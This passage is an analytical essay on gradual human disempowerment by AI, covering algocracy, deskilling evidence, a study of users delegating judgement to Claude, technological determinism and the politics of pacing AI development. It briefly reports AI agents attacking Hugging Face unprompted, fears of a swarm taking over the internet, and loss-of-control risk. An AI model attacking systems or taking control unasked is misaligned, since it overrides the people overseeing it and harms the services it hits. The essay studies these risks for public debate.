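Harari's book also assumes that humans are algorithms and lack free will. *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia* (McCay, 2018) challenges this with the work of David Hodgson, an Australian judge and philosopher. Hodgson distinguished algorithmic reasoning, in which premises and rules settle the answer, from *plausible reasoning*, in which the reasons are inconclusive. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend but would rather have dinner with a person they find attractive can't measure duty and desire on one scale. A judge who hears conflicting witnesses has a similar problem. Hodgson thought people resolve such cases by responding consciously to the whole situation.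 He argued that no law could dictate the response, because each situation is unique and laws apply only to classes of things.

If Hodgson is right, people have libertarian free will and a skill that employers will need as long as machines aren't conscious. People would also be harder for algorithms to manage, because nobody could fully predict their choices. McCay doesn't defend Hodgson's theory against its critics, however, and he admits that fairly good predictions might be enough to manage people. The step from uniqueness to freedom is also doubtful, because physics can explain how a snowflake melts even though every snowflake is unique.

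Even if Hodgson's theory is true, it offers little protection against a gradual loss of autonomy. It would explain why people lose something valuable when they hand a judgement to a machine that doesn't reason as they do. But people can still hand it over, and many already ask chatbots whether to keep a promise or go on a date.

### Rule by algorithm

Governments can delegate in the same gradual way. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions. Such a system can develop without a machine seizing power. A tax office might start with software that picks out people to audit when an official asks. Later, the software might issue summonses itself while an official watches and can cancel them. Eventually, the office might remove the official.

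Danaher is more worried about opacity than about privacy. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Taxpayers must be able to examine and dispute the factors that software uses to find tax cheats, even if they know the software is good at finding them. Trade secrets often prevent this, and machine-learning systems develop rules that even their programmers can't easily explain. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so understanding one may require understanding them all.

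Amazon's warehouses are a small example. People used to shelve similar goods together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room. The workers know that this saves space, but they need the software to find anything.

Danaher doesn't think people should simply resist such systems, because they have real benefits. Software can catch tax evasion that an understaffed office would miss, and careful design might make it less biased than officials. He also doubts the remedies. If the law required human review, most citizens would need experts to interpret the software, and power would pass to those experts. Another remedy is to give everyone an AI assistant that explains the other systems. When Danaher was writing, teams of a human and a computer played the best chess, but top-ranked players could be a disadvantage in these teams because they were too inclined to overrule the computer.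 A citizen with an excellent assistant might likewise do best by agreeing with it.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations to the public, but not in itself. It adds that algorithms might not have such obligations. That seems right about the software, but the officials who adopted it still have obligations, so if Ruth receives a summons, someone in the tax office owes her a reason she can respond to.

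### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because economies, cultures and states have always needed human beings to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money by being useful, and their spending gives companies a reason to supply what they want. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. Competition would push companies to drop human oversight. Young people would have less reason to train for work they expected AI to take over, which would leave employers more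 dependent on AI.

The warning signs could be misleading. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people still do some of the tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. So Amodei's point that the last tenth of a job becomes more valuable could hold for years and then suddenly fail. Even after the collapse, people might live well on investments or a basic income while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

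Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a belief can become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated, a belief could spread among them even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

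States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Harari observes that even Hitler and Stalin built schools and hospitals, because they needed healthy people for their armies and factories. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could give states a similar income, and it could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

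People could lose much of their leverage over a government even if the constitution and the right to strike stayed the same. If taxes on people's work supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue, a strike by a quarter of the workforce costs it 20 per cent of its income. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers supply only 8 per cent, the same strike costs it 2 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another can simply move the problem. This can happen even if no AI system disobeys anyone. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote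 the paper, adds that millions of unemployed citizens might turn to full-time activism, which could give governments that restricted civil liberties an advantage over those that didn't.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account is too deterministic. Every feedback loop in it makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people have argued over new technologies and organised for and against them. Their expectations alone can change events, as when customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could likewise cause a *social singularity*, an upheaval before the machines arrive. Countries might then adopt AI at very different speeds, and some might reverse course.

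Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would be difficult because pressure in each system spreads to the others, but they don't show that it would fail or measure how strong any of their loops are. They may also exaggerate how far institutions serve only the people they need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have votes and working relatives, and that these states still depend on the rest of the population. Nobody knows how well votes would protect pensioners if that dependence ended.

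The conflict that Jedlička predicts would do most to preserve people's influence if it came early, while people still did most of the work and strikes were powerful. But if wages rise before they collapse, AI would at first seem to be making most people better off, and workers may see little reason to strike until strikes no longer work.

### Losing the habit of judgement

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people could lose their autonomy even if AI always acted in their interests. Once AI was much more intelligent than people, those who followed its advice would live better than those who decided for themselves. Krook expects most people to follow it, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because they are tired. They would then lose abilities they had stopped using, including critical thinking, decision-making and caring for one another.

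Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge finds that someone can't manage their own affairs and puts a guardian in charge. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years. The AI case is more worrying because a court should find someone incapable before it appoints a guardian, whereas an AI assistant could cause the incapacity that later justifies its role.

His argument also assumes that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. That is too strong, since many people would give up some control over their cars to avoid a serious crash. He also suggests that insisting on making one's own decisions would be illogical if the results were worse, but people often care about doing something themselves. An amateur pianist isn't being illogical when she practises, even though she could hear better music on a recording.

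### What happens to skills

Researchers can test whether people lose skills when AI helps them, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can help by highlighting suspicious areas on the screen. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 procedures. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.5 per cent of procedures with AI and 27.3 per cent of those without it. AI mainly helped them find very small growths and made no significant difference to how often they found advanced adenomas.

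In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

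*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills after using AI. Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign AI at random, so the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend might explain the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would recover. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal.

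If the loss is real, it could make dependence hard to reverse. Suppose one hospital had both effects, a gain of 2.2 points when the software was on and a loss of 6 points when it was off. If q is the share of procedures with AI, patients benefit overall only when

2.2q > 6(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 73 per cent. The obvious way to help patients would be to use AI every time, and the doctors would then get no unassisted practice at all.

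Krook cites research that links students' use of chatbots to procrastination, memory loss and lower marks, but students who are short of time are also more likely to turn to ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not be the cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues give better evidence in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. An ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 raised their practice scores by 48 per cent, but when they later worked without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later harm. The experiment tested how students acquire a skill, not how experienced people lose one, but it shows that an assistant's design can matter a great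 deal.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Spotting adenomas is a much narrower ability than running one's own life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied something closer to autonomy. They used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or leave Claude in charge of actions that should express the user's values.

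Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. Personal subjects were riskier. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

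In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train models on such ratings could end up training them to take over more of these decisions.

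Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that users had actually come to hold distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that users had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot. Moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users had sent feedback on, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

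The study covers one company's product and didn't follow individuals over time, so it can't show whether anyone became less able to decide for themselves. Claude did the grading, although more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had some stake in the results.

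### When delegation leaves people free

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and can still go wherever they want. They don't treat deference as a loss in itself either, since it may fit a person's own values. Delegation is most likely to preserve autonomy when people can understand what they have delegated, take it back, and still act without it. Familiar systems meet these conditions to different degrees:

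| System | Can its users understand it? | Can they stop using it? | Can they act without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Well enough to notice a wrong destination | Yes | Yes, if they can still read a map |
| Colonoscopy software | They can see what it highlights | Yes, if the hospital agrees | Yes, but perhaps less well than before |
| Amazon's warehouse software | They know its purpose but can't follow its workings | Not while they work there | No |
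| Ruth's assistant, after ten years | Not unless it explains its rankings | Yes | Barely |

Ruth can understand her assistant well enough without knowing its code. She needs to know that it ranks jobs by salary, because she can then see that it isn't ranking them by what she wants. People also need to be able to stop without losing too much, as well as having the legal right to stop. Otherwise that right could mean as little as Ruth's right to refuse an implant that everyone else in her office has accepted.

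The ability to act without a system is the easiest to lose unnoticed, because people discover the loss only when they need the skill. Practice would help, but if doctors did 100 colonoscopies without AI to stay sharp, they would probably miss adenomas in about two patients whom the software would have helped, judging by the detection figures. Recordings of old procedures might provide some of the practice without that risk to patients.

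Not everyone has to keep every skill. A ship needs only one or two people who can navigate without GPS, as long as the others can rely on them. Whole societies are harder to protect, because Ruth could meet all three conditions and still live in a state that no longer needed anybody's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Voters might then at least notice the change while they still had some leverage.

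Ruth's hospital could have kept two of its ten clerks and had them run the payroll by hand every December, but each year a manager would have asked why the hospital was still paying them.

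## If the singularity is inevitable, what choice does humanity have?

People who build AI have often talked about superintelligence as inevitable, much as a manager who wanted to replace the last two payroll clerks could say that automation was coming anyway. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). The Harvard Crimson reported that Ball told his Harvard audience he detested "the sense of inevitability". He thinks the industry's belief in human displacement rests on it.

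"Inevitable" can mean at least three different things. If physical determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled whether anyone will build a superintelligence, but they may have settled that nobody will. *Technological determinism*, in the strong form that Jedlička describes, holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. This could be true even if many events happen by chance. A third claim is that competition makes it too risky for anyone to stop alone, even if everyone would prefer to stop. That risk depends on what rivals stand to gain, and laws and treaties can sometimes change those gains.

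### Does technology develop by its own logic?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held an extreme form of technological determinism. In *The Technological Society*, he uses "technique" to mean the one best way of doing something, which includes the methods of police and propagandists as well as machines. Ellul claims that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available, whether for good or evil. He quotes the politician Jacques Soustelle on the atomic bomb: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul thinks good intentions make no difference. For example, he argues that police who want to be sure of catching every criminal have to watch everyone, so better policing leads to total surveillance whichever party is in power.

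Ellul argues that atomic research had to produce a bomb before power stations, because a bomb was much simpler to make. But he also says that all the research, peaceful and military, would have stopped if governments had not paid for it, so by his own account they could have had neither bombs nor power stations.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, so no society could have had nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, sudden leaps are rare, and scientists can broadly predict what will come next. He attributed this order to limits on what people know and can make. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required metalworkers who could cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton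 still had trouble fitting the piston.

Even if technologies must be developed in a fixed order, nobody is obliged to take the next step. Heilbroner accepted that societies influence the direction of technology. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France, then started independently in England, but failed to take root in either country because governments and customers showed little interest. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that technological determinism is mainly a problem of periods when technology changes quickly and public control is weak, and that it would remain a problem until people had far more control.

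*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed a version that allows for such detours. Under its *technological completion conjecture*, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Governments can neglect a technology, but progress elsewhere will keep making it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. For example, if a superintelligence cost $100 billion to build and the price halved every two years, it would cost about $98 million after twenty years, which thousands of companies could afford.

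The conjecture could be false if some possible technology is too difficult ever to develop, or if people never develop it. It also has no deadline, so it would be consistent with a delay of two centuries. Bostrom points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it. Humanity could know how to build a superintelligence and still decide not to, though it would have to keep making that choice for as long as the knowledge survived.

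Other critics examine the language of inevitability. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) discusses an essay in which Altman wrote of "the path to the Intelligence Age", and objects that a path implies a destination that exists whether or not anyone chooses to go there. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), such stories hide political choices, such as the decision to use AI in policing and healthcare with little democratic oversight. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than about the machines. These criticisms are useful, but a forecast can be correct even if the forecaster describes it misleadingly. They matter most if belief in the forecast helps make it come true.

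### The idle argument

Suppose that someone will in fact build a superintelligence. It may seem to follow that trying to prevent it, or to make it safer, is a waste of effort. Ancient philosophers knew this reasoning as the *idle argument*, or lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *de Fato*, gives the example of a sick person:

1. Either fate has settled that you will recover, or it has settled that you won't.
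2. If it has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If it has settled that you won't, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He distinguished *simple* outcomes, which will happen whatever a person does, from *conjoined* ones, which depend on something else happening too. A mortal's death is simple, but Laius fathering Oedipus is conjoined, because he can't do it without sleeping with a woman. If the patient is fated to recover because a doctor treats her, then the treatment is fated too, and it can still be true that she would die without it.

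The mistake is in the words "whether or not". "You will recover" describes what will happen, while "you would recover even without a doctor" describes what would happen in different circumstances, and the first doesn't imply the second. A singularity would clearly be a conjoined outcome, because it would require people to design chips, build power stations and lend money, and governments to let them. Even someone certain that it was coming could not conclude that it would still come if they all stopped.

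Chrysippus's reply shows that action can be effective, but not that people are free. According to Cicero, the sceptic Carneades objected that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power. This old dispute about determinism applies equally to building a superintelligence and to banning one.

Later writers credited Chrysippus and Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, with comparing a person to a dog tied to a cart. The dog can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it goes where the cart goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* doubts that Chrysippus meant this in the obvious way, because it would make people's decisions irrelevant to where they ended up. The obvious meaning fits technological determinism better. The claim that AI is coming and people can only adapt puts humanity in the dog's position, even though people are the ones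 building AI.

The idle argument is more persuasive when it concerns one person. If an engineer resigns from an AI company, the company will probably hire another, and superintelligence may arrive on almost the same day. But even if no one person can prevent it, people might be able to do so together, just as an election can depend on the voters even though no single vote decides it. The difficulty is getting enough people to stop at once.

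### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, can each race to build a superintelligence or hold back. Each scores the possible results from 1 to 4, where 4 is best. A's score comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. So they both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise without malice or stupidity, and a promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

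A penalty for racing can change the result. Suppose an authority catches a racer with probability q and imposes a penalty worth F points. Racing then scores 1 − qF points more than holding back, whatever the other side does, so both should hold back when qF is more than 1. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of racers, any penalty above 1.25 points is enough. A government could penalise companies within its borders this way, but no authority can reliably punish both the United States and China.

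Inspection can help even without an authority. Suppose each side can hold back on condition that the other does, and has an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time to catch up. A cheat who is caught gets 2, because both sides then race, and an undetected cheat gets 4. On average, cheating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 for keeping the agreement. The table becomes:

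| | B holds back unless it catches A racing | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back unless it catches B racing | 3, 3 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| A races | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Now neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping, but neither gains by being the first to stop if both are already racing. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that B will. If both sides are convinced that a race is inevitable, they will race and seem to have been right, so the belief can do real harm even if it starts out false.

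The scores also depend on how dangerous each side thinks winning would be. If the winner had a probability d of losing control of its machine and scoring 0, racing alone in the first table would be worth 4(1 − d). That is less than 3 when d is above 25 per cent, so a side that trusted its rival to hold back would have no reason to cheat.

Larger groups make agreement harder. If ten companies each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping their word, all ten would keep it only about 60 per cent of the time.

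### Have people ever held back?

Human reproductive cloning is a good test of Ellul's law. Researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and nearly thirty years after Dolly there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. People have the basic technique and have not used it for this purpose, which Ellul said could not happen.

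Human cloning is a much weaker test of the claim about competition. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, so anyone trying the same with humans would have risked many failed pregnancies and sick children. Few people wanted a cloned baby, and a country that produced one would have gained no wealth or military power, so there was little reason to race even if nobody else did. A superintelligence could give its owner an enormous advantage, and many of the steps towards it are already profitable. A single secret superintelligence might also change the rest of the world far more than one secret cloning clinic would.

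Weapons are a closer comparison. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In the 1963 test-ban treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop only the nuclear tests that others could detect from far away, which were those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

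Some AI development is hard to hide, like nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The largest systems need huge data centres and specialised chips from a few factories, which is why the plan in *AI 2040* begins with chips. Work on better algorithms is more like underground testing, since a small team can do it unseen. An agreement that limited only chips would become less effective as algorithms improved.

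### Slowing down in 2026

By September, Amodei was arguing that people could and should control the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of emphasis. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because using the weak models of the time to learn how to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considered current models worth studying, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

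His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. The evaluators raise q, the chance of catching a cheat in the race. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democracies would then agree, with governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

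In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. This would reward companies that hold back instead of penalizing those that don't. But he admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

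In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose the evaluators and set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

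In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *AI #197* (2026), he writes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence if nobody has a good plan even for one that does what people want.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw the attempt to build superintelligence. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would pause advanced AI development indefinitely and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls this an unprecedented expansion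 of government power over technology and speech. It also argues that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier plan to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits, which a pause would reduce.

The contradiction is not serious, since a person can want a share of whatever the industry earns and still want it to earn less. The worry about power is stronger, because a department that could find every forbidden experiment would need to know a great deal about what people do with their computers for as long as the ban lasted. Long prison sentences would give American companies a reason to hold back but would not affect a laboratory in China. The bill directs the administration to pursue international agreements, and much of the bill's value would depend on whether they worked.

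On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A declaration alone would not change the first table, but the compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, which could change what a government expects its rivals to do.

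### Choices that successors can't undo

Burnham's "always" is a promise on behalf of people not yet born, and one of its merits is that they could break it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of *value lock-in*, in which one set of values comes to govern the world and persists for an extremely long time. Earlier rulers who wanted this had to rely on heirs who died, changed their minds or misread their instructions. A superintelligence could copy its aims exactly and enforce them without growing old, so if the governments of 1700 had had one, it might still be protecting the slave trade.

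Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law should expire after that long. His standard would allow a ten-year trial of machine rule but not a permanent handover. Longer lives would extend the limit, perhaps to several centuries if nobody aged.

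Jefferson's rule can't cover everything, because some choices are permanent whatever people decide. Delaying superintelligence, for example, is irreversible for anyone who dies waiting. About 60 million people die each year, and if a superintelligence could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

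If one generation delays building a superintelligence, the next can still build it, but if it builds one that nobody can remove, later generations can't undo that choice. This is a reason to accept a considerable delay, though not an endless one. It also suggests that a generation may fairly try to make permanent a rule against installing any ruler that people can't remove, because that rule takes one option from later generations to protect most of their others. Permanent rules about how they should worship or what they should want can't be justified in this way.
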